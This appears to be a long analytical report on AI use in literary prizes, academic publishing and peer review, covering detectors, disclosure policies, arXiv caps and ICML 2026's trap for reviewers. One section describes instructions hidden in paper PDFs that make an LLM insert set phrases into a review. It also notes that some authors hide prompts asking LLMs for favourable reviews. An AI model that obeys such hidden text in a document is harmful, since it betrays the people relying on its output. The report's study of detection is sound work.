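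The hours make it less likely that the story was pasted in from a chatbot, but they don't rule out that somebody slowly retyped a chatbot's story. The correspondence may be better evidence because it involved another person. A finding of "no evidence" is more modest than the Commonwealth Foundation's conclusion, and is probably the most that a review of this kind can support.

*The Atlantic* defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners fully human (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). This is weaker support than it sounds, because a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of human stories would still clear 25 in a row about one time in 20. Pangram's true error rate may well be much lower, and NPR reports that in most studies it wrongly flagged no human writing in non-native English. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, nevertheless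 attributes the accusations to racism. Even an unbiased detector would do unequal harm if people ran it mostly on writers from certain countries.

By contrast, the Académie Goncourt, which awards the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, removed Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* from its list of sixteen. It called the book "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). In September, an anonymous account on X had accused the Haitian-Canadian author of using AI to write almost all of the novel. Pangram's analysis supported the charge, as did a specialist in textual analysis who had noticed repeated turns of phrase and an unusually uniform style. Separate allegations that Orélien had plagiarised earlier texts also played a part in the removal. The academy's president later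 told RTL, in *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), that every detector pointed the same way. But detectors may share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

Better evidence came almost a month after the academy's decision. Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, had said in September it could neither confirm nor rule out the allegations. It then collected all the working versions of the novel and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata, according to *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026). Boréal concluded that Orélien had used AI in the writing process despite repeated assurances to the contrary, and ended its relationship with the author. The same day, Orélien admitted using AI for research, according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa,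 2026).

Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* that the traces do not show what the AI did. They support a finding that Orélien used AI somewhere in the process, but they do not establish the academy's much stronger statement that the novel was largely AI's work, though that may still be true. The two reviews suggest that working files are worth asking for, since similar evidence helped Kundizeza and damaged Orélien.

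### Declarations, and prizes that allow AI

From 2027, the Caine Prize will require an AI declaration for every story that publishers submit and another from each shortlisted writer. It has also promised guidance for judges and a published process for handling complaints. Declarations establish in advance what counts as a breach, which makes a later penalty easier to justify. They will not stop a writer who is determined to lie, and the Commonwealth writers had already made one.

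Other prizes permit AI and ask entrants to disclose its use. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 prizes and counted 491 as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT, so a reader would learn little about either work from the label "AI-assisted". Disclosure does seem to prevent the worst disputes. In 2025, by contrast, the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition of a prize-winning web novel and changed its rules after the author said that AI had produced most of it.

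### Does it matter how an artist made the work?

The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that every work of art is partly a performance, which people admire as someone's achievement. A listener who loves a piano recording for its speed has reason to think less of it after learning that an engineer sped it up, even though the sound is the same. By this reasoning, a jury that praises a novelist's ear for rhythm is mistaken if the rhythm came from a chatbot. The Académie Goncourt took a similar view, describing its central role as promoting and honouring literature written by women and men (Agence France-Presse, *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection*, 2026).

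The usual reply is that readers get the same words whether or not AI helped write them. Alfred Lessing defended a version of this view in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), using Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers to argue that a painting is no less beautiful after it is exposed as a fake. At least seven people read each winning Commonwealth story, and if one of those stories moved them, learning how it was made could not show that it hadn't.

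This reply seems right about the pleasure of reading, but it does not settle who should win a prize. Lessing accepted that a forgery lacks originality, which is an achievement of the artist. People reading for pleasure can ignore that achievement, but a committee choosing one writer from more than 7,800 entrants is awarding money and attention for it. The reply also depends on juries reading closely. Kejera describes first readers, often volunteers, who get through hundreds of stories in a short time and tend to favour those whose point they can grasp quickly, and AI can produce many such stories.

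Apart from the question of achievement, how documentary and scientific photographs are made also matters because viewers take them as evidence of something that happened. Hirst objected to the Nikon video partly because a film about a sick child's airway has to be factually correct, and its beauty would not make up for showing cilia unlike any patient's.

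## Journals that ask authors to declare AI use

Journals have mostly responded to AI writing with disclosure rules. An editor cannot interview every author and read their old drafts, as the Commonwealth and Caine prizes did with a handful of writers, so journals ask authors what they used and generally take their word for it. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that AI cannot be an author and that researchers must declare using it. Large publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, now have similar requirements.

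### What authors must declare

The machine-learning conference ICLR had one of the broadest disclosure rules for its 2026 meeting. Authors had to disclose any use of an LLM, from fixing grammar to suggesting the research idea, both in the paper and on the submission form. A human author was responsible for the research even if an LLM had produced all of it.

In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written submissions, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use, meaning it would reject them without judging their merits. Detection software would flag papers for a closer look, but the organisers would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to nonexistent papers.

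ICLR (2026) explains that it enforced the policy on papers largely by looking for invented references. Software compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases and web searches. It produced many false positives, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR was therefore likely to catch a careless author who pasted in an LLM's invented references, but not one who let an LLM write the whole paper and then checked the references.

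ICLR 2027's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is more specific. It requires a section on AI use and sorts common tasks into two lists. Authors must disclose AI help with tasks on the first list, such as proposing hypotheses, writing proofs, generating synthetic data and translating. The policy only recommends disclosing help with tasks on the second, such as drafting parts of the paper or editing it for readability. Some cases are still unclear, because "implement methods" is on the first list and "create or edit software code" is on the second, and in machine learning these are often the same job.

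Other conferences give authors less guidance. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. Most of these policies closely followed those of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

### How many authors comply

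*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest study of these rules. It covers 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields in a standard ranking, and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without a declaration. The other 1,529 journals did not mention AI.

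Nobody can reliably tell whether AI helped with a particular abstract, so He and Bu estimated the share written by AI in large groups of abstracts. LLMs use some adjectives much more often than people do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 10% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2.8% of a group of real abstracts, the best guess is that AI wrote 20% of the group, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. He and Bu did this for all the adjectives together, choosing the share that makes the observed words most probable.

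The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. Three other ways of estimating AI use showed similar trends, although two of them also relied on word frequencies and so may have the same flaws.

This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The policies generally ask authors to declare AI use, and very few try to prevent it, so AI writing could have grown just as fast if every author had obeyed. He and Bu also could not separate light polishing from wholesale generation. They did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the published papers. Authors may also finish a paper before choosing a journal, in which case the journal's policy cannot have influenced how they wrote it.

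He and Bu's count of disclosures is a more direct test. They searched the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023, for the names of AI tools and for words such as "use" and "assist". They then used an LLM to separate the matching passages that declared writing help from those that described using AI in experiments. This left 76 declarations, or about 0.1% of the papers since 2023.

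That figure is not a compliance rate, because many authors had nothing to declare. The count covers only declarations in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it may have missed some in a separate section before the references, and it could not include those in cover letters or submission forms. The sample also overrepresented papers that were free to download.

Even so, the shortfall is too large for these gaps to explain. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but He and Bu estimate there were still about 40 AI-assisted papers for every one that contained a declaration. Even if their search had missed nine out of ten declarations, only about a quarter of the AI-assisted papers would have contained one.

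There is also little sign that the policies caused the disclosures. Two-thirds of the papers with a declaration appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If the policies had made no difference, the proportion would be roughly the same, unless journals with a policy published an unusually small share of all the papers.

Authors disclose AI use much more often at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. These papers are more recent than most of He and Bu's, and they come from a field where AI use is common. The conferences also made disclosure easy to remember, because ICLR encouraged a separate section for it and EMNLP put a question about it on the submission checklist.

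Even when many authors disclose AI use, their statements may not be informative. In 95 ICLR submissions, authors declared in identical words that an LLM had polished the text but had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Shared authorship did not account for the repetition, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement may be true of many of the 95 papers, but authors who copy a statement have probably not thought hard about whether it describes their own work.

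### What readers want to know

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists when authors should disclose AI use. The participants rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The table compares some of their ratings with what authors actually disclosed:

| Task that AI helped with | Average rating | Share of ICLR 2026 statements mentioning it | Share of EMNLP 2025 statements mentioning it |
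|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly declare the uses of AI that readers care least about. This must be partly because far more authors use AI to edit prose than to generate data. Readers cannot tell from the declarations how many authors used AI for more important tasks and did not declare it.

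Ratings also depended on how closely a person supervised the AI. They rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose checking, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of it and checked the AI's output closely. This makes sense, but it is hard to turn into a rule because authors would have to judge their own supervision.

Of the survey's participants, 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for the work, and 62% wanted an account of how people had checked the AI's output. Fewer than half wanted to know which model the authors had used. Most statements did not meet these expectations. Only 23% of statements at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP accepted responsibility. Almost half of ICLR's listed things the authors had not used AI for, which was the detail participants wanted least. The participants were volunteers and may have had stronger views than most researchers,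 but ICLR's example statement for 2027 follows Mohapatra and Pruthi's template almost word for word.

A form can help authors write better statements. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reports a study in which 31 academics wrote one statement unaided and another with a form that asked about each kind of AI use. The statements written with the form were 127 characters longer on average and more complete, and the academics felt no less comfortable with them. But a form filled in at the end of a project depends on memory. The paper cites an experiment in which people who had mixed their own ideas with an AI's often misremembered a week later which ideas were their own.

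Even a complete and honest statement of how researchers used AI does not show whether they understand the result, as Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough*. Shakiba makes much the same point about students. A researcher who reports using an LLM to suggest citations may have read all of them or none.

### Whether readers mark declared work down

Authors have some reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments covering different jobs and tasks, in which people consistently trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who did not. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites similar work by Reif and colleagues, who found that people saw employees as less competent and less motivated when they got help from AI than when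 they got help from other people.

Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway that is closer to publishing. In it, 402 Americans who were not researchers read about a scientist who delegated part of a project to either an LLM or a PhD student. They considered it less morally acceptable to use the LLM and expected the work to be less accurate. But they knew nothing about how the scientist had checked the output, so they had little besides the disclosure to judge by.

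The evidence is mixed. Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, in which readers rated research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of AI help. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by an LLM highest for clarity, and fully LLM-written ones lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about where it came from. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased their trust.

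The penalty therefore probably depends on what the author declares and on what readers would otherwise assume. Readers may barely penalize an author who admits to light editing, particularly in a field where they suspect everyone of using AI, but the penalty is likely to be larger for admitting that an LLM proposed the hypothesis. None of these experiments measured how much a declaration changes a real paper's chance of acceptance.

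### When it pays to declare

An author who cares only about getting published will declare AI use if the penalty for hiding it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than what they would lose by declaring it.

Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, close to the 27.4% of submissions that ICLR accepted in 2026, and declaring AI use would lower that chance to 20%. If the author hides the AI use and the conference finds out, it rejects the paper. With a 20% chance of getting caught, an author who hides AI use has a 0.8 × 25% = 20% chance of acceptance, the same as an author who declares it. Hiding therefore improves the chance of acceptance only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%.

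The threshold depends on how good the paper is, because rejection costs a strong paper more than a weak one:

| Chance of acceptance if the author hides AI use and avoids detection | Cost of declaring | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 50% |
| 25% | 5 points | 20% |
| 60% | 5 points | About 8% |

If declaring AI use lowers every paper's chance of acceptance by the same number of percentage points, the threat of rejection for hiding it is least effective for the weakest papers, which waste the most reviewing time. If declaring instead lowered each paper's chance by a fifth, it would be the better choice for every paper once the chance of detection exceeded 20%.

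Few venues are likely to catch a careful author 20% of the time. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in 2026, or 4% of submissions, and that figure includes every kind of violation. An author who had checked the references probably faced a much lower risk. Most ICLR papers included a statement anyway, so authors must have motives other than fear of being caught. Some are honest, and many lose almost nothing by admitting to a grammar check. The calculation applies better to uses that authors would be embarrassed to declare.

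A venue can try to change the calculation by raising the penalty. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, threatens a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked LLM output. If an author considered that as bad as losing 100 points, a detection rate of just over 5% would be enough. But CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist or comments that the model left in the text. If that standard catches 1% of authors who hide AI use, the expected penalty is only one point. Moreover, the suspension is for failing to check the output, so an author who declares AI use can still receive it.

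Another option is to treat a missing or false declaration as evidence. The 2026 NeurIPS conference did this in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and authors had to state how they had used it. The chairs then ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the submissions and scored each paper by the share of its passages that looked AI-generated. They rejected any paper that scored 90% or more, and lowered the threshold to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

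The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, including 22 under the lower threshold. For another 123, they asked authors to show that their AI use had complied with the policy. About 62% of submissions, or roughly 600 papers, scored at least 50%, so around 300 of those faced neither action. Under the chairs' stated rules, their authors must have declared some AI use. Declaring AI use therefore protected authors, which is unusual. But authors who truly had not used AI also faced the lower threshold, so they would suffer most from any false positives.

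A venue can also make declaring less risky for authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding declarations of language help from reviewers while they assess a paper, because admitting to AI translation may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. This seems right for translation and editing, but it would not work for AI-generated data, because reviewers need to know about that to judge the method.

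### The case for keeping the rule

A disclosure rule can make publishing less fair if honest authors face a penalty that dishonest ones avoid. This is a serious objection, especially to rules that require authors to declare every trivial use of AI.

But disclosure also gives other researchers information they need to repeat the work or look for errors, such as whether an LLM labelled the data or wrote the analysis code. NeurIPS focused on this purpose for its 2025 conference, asking authors to describe an LLM's role when it was an important part of the method. Authors have less reason to hide such a use, since it is part of what they are reporting, and a reader who tries to reproduce the results may notice if they leave it out.

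An honest declaration at submission can also help an author if a detector's result later leads to an accusation of breaking the rules, as Mohapatra and Pruthi note. Suppose an author writes a paper in Portuguese, translates it with an LLM, and declares the translation at submission. If a detector then flags the paper, the editor already has an innocent explanation and does not have to weigh one offered only after the accusation.

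Norms may change too. A study by He and Bu suggests that policies are moving some researchers towards declaring their AI use, although its data cannot show that the policies caused the rise in declarations. Clearer rules would probably help. Bradford reports in *The Scientist* that the critic Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. Ending the exemption would remove the ambiguity but produce many more statements about grammar. ICLR's approach for 2027 seems better, even if its lists need work. It requires disclosure for uses that affect the research and only recommends it for the rest.

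Disclosure of AI use is worth requiring as part of reporting a method. It is much less useful for enforcing a ban, because authors who have broken the ban have the most reason to lie. Conferences that restrict how reviewers use AI have the same problem, and ICML 2026 set a trap for reviewers instead of relying on them to report their own AI use.

### Limiting submissions instead

Better disclosure would not reduce the number of papers somebody has to read. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that each person could submit at most two papers a month to arXiv from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what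 to expect of authors who use AI.

The announcement describes how AI has weakened another sign of effort, the rate at which an author produces papers. One person's output used to have an obvious practical limit, and moderators restricted anyone far above it. Now that AI makes parts of research faster, a high rate no longer means much. The new limit applies whether or not an author used AI, so arXiv does not have to find out.

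The limit also gives authors a reason to be selective. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected submissions count towards it, so a researcher with five AI-assisted drafts has to decide which two are worth posting this month. But papers that a co-author submits do not count, so a team of four could still post eight a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different members submit.

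In October, the first month counted under the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is not enough to show that the limit failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. But a limit on each person can do little if much of the growth comes from more people submitting one or two papers each, or from teams dividing submissions among their members.

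ICLR's guidelines for 2027 set limits that are harder to avoid because they count every co-author. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, and the organisers reject any excess at random. Twenty is generous, so this will affect very few people. A second, much stricter limit applies when none of a paper's authors has published at a major machine-learning venue, and so none is qualified to review. Each of them may then submit only that one paper. This saves reviewing time, but it restricts only newcomers, including those who wrote every word themselves.

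## How ICML 2026 caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Authors who receive a peer review usually cannot tell whether the reviewer spent a day reading the paper carefully or had an LLM write the review in under a minute. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced that it had caught hundreds of reviewers using LLMs after they had agreed not to.

ICML reviews papers much as a journal does, but to a deadline. Reviewers read full papers without knowing who wrote them, score each from 1 to 6 and write a report on it. An area chair oversees the discussion of each paper and recommends a decision to more senior organisers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, and accepted 26.6% of the papers. Submissions had almost quadrupled since 2023.

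Much of the reviewing is compulsory. Under ICML's reciprocal reviewing rules, submitters must nominate a qualified author of each paper as a reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help run the conference. A reviewer who neglects the job can lose their own papers. These rules give the organisers unusual power over reviewers, but also bring in people who might not have volunteered.

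### Two policies on AI

ICML had banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe a survey in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. Only 74 people answered, but the organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field. They therefore adopted two:

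- Policy A banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own reviews. They could not ask an LLM to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest an outline or write the review.

Authors could insist on policy A for their paper only if every co-author who was also a reviewer would accept it too. They did so for 29% of main-track papers. About half the reviewers said they would follow either policy, and the organisers assigned many of them to A. Nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow A. The people ICML later punished had therefore accepted the ban, although some had only said they would not mind it.

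### Two phrases hidden in each paper

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that an LLM would see but a person reading it would not. The instruction told the LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was about one in 14.4 billion. Software then searched each review for its paper's two phrases.

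Choosing the phrases at random protects people who happen to write like an LLM. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, points out that a test based on typical LLM wording would repeatedly accuse an honest reviewer who naturally wrote that way. With random phrases, the risk of a false positive does not depend on assumptions about how people write.

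The organisers reported a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, which is the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under policy A. This is much stricter than an error rate of 0.0001 per review. At that rate, a test would be expected to flag about five honest reviews out of 53,000, and would almost certainly flag at least one.

To see how the overall figure can be so low, suppose every honest review happens to contain eight phrases from the list. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, so the chance that a review contains its own paper's pair is 28 in 14.4 billion. Across 53,000 reviews, the chance of even one match is about 0.0001.

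That calculation covers only coincidences. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it to warn the organisers would also have used both phrases without breaking any rule, so a person checked every flagged review before ICML acted.

### Why the count is a floor

The organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under policy A. These came from 506 reviewers, of whom 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which those 398 were the nominated reciprocal reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the 795 reviews. For 51 reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained violations, so ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. The original announcement described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, which the organisers corrected on 26 March.

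The true number of violations was certainly higher. In tests before the submission deadline, most LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The organisers also said that the method was not hard to get around and might catch only the most careless reviewers, those who gave an LLM the PDF and pasted its output into the review form. It would not detect someone who asked an LLM what was wrong with a paper and wrote up the answer in their own words.

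Kim and colleagues later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those ICML had caught. Of the 732 who said they had been under policy A, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. ICML had caught about 5% of all policy A reviewers, so the survey suggests that ICML missed several times as many as it caught. Respondents were few and unusually conscientious, with 41% holding the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. But adjusting for this barely changed the result.

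The count also measures broken promises rather than bad reviews. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that they were "not making a judgment call" about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A policy A reviewer broke the rule by having an LLM tidy the grammar of a thoughtful report, but could dash off a useless report by hand without breaking it.

ICML ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews under policy B and flagged 2.9% of them, but took no action. Those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and ask it to polish their text, so the phrases might have appeared in a legitimate review. The lower rate under policy A suggests the promise had some effect, though people who dislike using LLMs were also more likely to choose that policy.

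### How statistical detectors compare

Most AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns in the finished text, so they need no hidden instruction. Some use an LLM to calculate how predictable each word is from the words before it. LLMs tend to produce more predictable words than people do, so these detectors flag text whose predictability is above a threshold. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead use a model trained to tell human texts from AI-written counterparts, using large numbers of both.

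Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on peer reviews. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without an LLM, and had several LLMs polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows results for three detectors, using the newer LLMs and more varied prompts for the AI-assisted reviews:

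| Detector | Fully AI-written reviews labelled AI | Human reviews labelled AI | AI-polished human reviews labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (free, based on predictability) | About 70% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The commercial detectors may have trained on some of these old reviews, which would make them look more accurate than they are. But other tests also found few false positives on purely human text. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes research by Jabarian and Imas on about 2,000 passages, including news articles and résumés. Three commercial detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts. But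 Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field.

The newer detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged none of the human reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection, but still often labelled the polished ones as AI. This makes detectors especially unsuitable for policy B, which allows polishing. The organisers noted when they wrote the policy that allowing polishing would rule out certain detection tools.

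Policy A prohibited AI polishing, so organisers using a detector would want to count texts it labels "mixed" as well as those it labels AI. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found that false positives became much more common when "mixed" counted as AI.

Tests on old writing may also underestimate the false positive rate on new writing, since people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that general-purpose LLMs detect AI text well, with almost no false positives, but that their false positive rate rose on newer text.

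### Small error rates across 53,000 reviews

Suppose an LLM wrote 5% of the 53,000 policy A reviews, or 2,650, and a detector catches 95% of those. It correctly flags about 2,518 reviews. The table shows how many of the other 50,350 it would flag at different false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Honest reviews flagged | Share of all flagged reviews that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10 | 0.4% |
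| 0.1% | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 504 | 17% |
| 3% | 1,511 | 37.5% |

A detector that correctly clears 99% of human-written reviews would still flag around 500 of them, and one in six of its flags would be wrong. That share grows as cheating becomes rarer. If an LLM had written only 1% of the reviews, the same detector would flag about 504 LLM-written reviews and 525 human-written ones, so a flagged reviewer would more likely be innocent than guilty.

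Pangram's error rate on purely human text seems to be near the top of the table, which would make Pangram good enough for choosing which reviews a person should examine. Rejecting someone's paper on that basis alone is harder to justify, because even ten false accusations are too many and the person examining the review may have no other evidence. The hidden phrases gave ICML far stronger evidence but missed most violations.

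Detectors are somewhat safer to use on papers than on reviews. NeurIPS, which used Pangram to screen position papers, explains that the software normally divides a text into passages of 250 to 350 words and classifies each one. A paper contains many passages, but a typical review contains only about one, so a single error decides the result. Saha and colleagues note that a paper merely polished with AI should rarely have half its passages flagged if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because an author's style could cause them throughout the paper.

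### Did AI write a fifth of ICLR's reviews?

The best-known estimate of AI use by reviewers comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews had some AI involvement. As a check, Pangram ran the same model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

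That check makes it unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were written entirely by people. But Saha and colleagues object that Pangram often labels work "AI" when a person and an LLM produced it together. They had LLMs expand a person's main criticisms into full reviews, and Pangram labelled more than 90% of these "AI" instead of "mixed". The 21% is probably a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews worded largely by an LLM, but it probably overstates the share of reviewers who left the whole judgment to one.

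Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of ICML reviews and estimated that only 52% of the reviews of policy A papers were human-written, compared with 37% for policy B papers. Spelling checkers are unlikely to explain the low figure for policy A, since Saha and colleagues found that edits like those made by the writing assistant Grammarly did not cause the same errors as LLM polishing. The share of reviewers who broke policy A may therefore be well above the 22.5% who admitted to it.

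### Whether the ban changed the reviews

ICML also ran a randomised trial of the two policies. Kim and colleagues report that the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed policy B and moved a random tenth of them to policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively. Reviews of the papers left under policy B were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated those reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the extra length may account for about half of the difference.

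In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either, and 940 papers received reviews from both groups. Policy B reviews were again a little longer, but their average scores were the same and area chairs rated them no higher.

These results show the effect of the rules, which many reviewers broke, and only indirectly the effect of AI use. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written in the group randomly assigned to policy A and 35% in the group assigned to policy B. If the ban changed who wrote only 13 in every 100 reviews, a half-point change in those reviews' scores, up or down, would move the average by less than 0.07, which is within the trial's margin of error. The groups probably differed much more in whether reviewers used LLMs at all, since 91.5% of policy B reviewers in the survey reported some use. The trial is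 therefore fairly good evidence that help with understanding and polishing changes scores little, but weak evidence about reviews that an LLM wrote.

Emi had found that ICLR reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and inferred that reviewers were relying on AI for their judgments as well as their wording. Some may have been, but generous or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use an LLM.

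### Objections to the trap and the penalty

Some reviewers think organisers should not deceive them, even to catch cheats. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) covers a similar scheme at the 2026 NeurIPS conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had initially rejected a paper because he found the hidden text and assumed the authors had put it there. The mistake was natural because some authors do hide instructions asking LLMs for a favourable review, which ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

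Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of the paper that introduced the method, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". Shah gave no figures, but the objection still seems weak in ICML's case, because the organisers had announced in December that they planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use, and the method was public for almost the entire reviewing period. The text also had no effect on reviewers who kept their promise, except to confuse any who found it.

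The penalty is harder to defend, because it also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. If the 497 papers were typical submissions, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them. In the organisers' favour, the rules had warned that a reviewer's violation could lead to the rejection of all that reviewer's papers, whatever their merit, and ICML rejected only those for which the offender was the nominated reviewer. Co-authors had also benefited from the reviewing this person was supposed to do in return. But reviewing is confidential, so they could not have checked how their colleague was doing it. Banning the individual from submitting or reviewing for some years, as some survey respondents suggested, would be fairer, though it might not deter a reviewer about to leave the field.

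Punishing only careless reviewers also does little about the many who hide their AI use better or are unsure what counts as a violation. In the survey, 36.5% of policy B reviewers admitted to at least one use that their policy explicitly banned, such as asking an LLM to brainstorm feedback or draft part of the review. Respondents often blamed their workload or said it was unclear which uses were allowed. Several praised the hidden phrases but considered them "already obsolete".

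Many respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign and to stop policing the tools they use. Others proposed that the conference provide its own LLM and log how reviewers use it. Unlike hidden phrases or a detector, a log would show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or for a verdict on the paper, but only if the reviewer used no other LLM.

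## Hiring: cover letters and take-home tests after language models

Employers have almost no leverage over applicants, whereas ICML had leverage over its reviewers because they wanted the conference to publish their own papers. An employer can reject someone who secretly uses AI, but only if it finds out. Employers also care less than a conference does about whether someone kept a promise. They mainly want to know who will do the job well, and cover letters and take-home tests used to help them guess.

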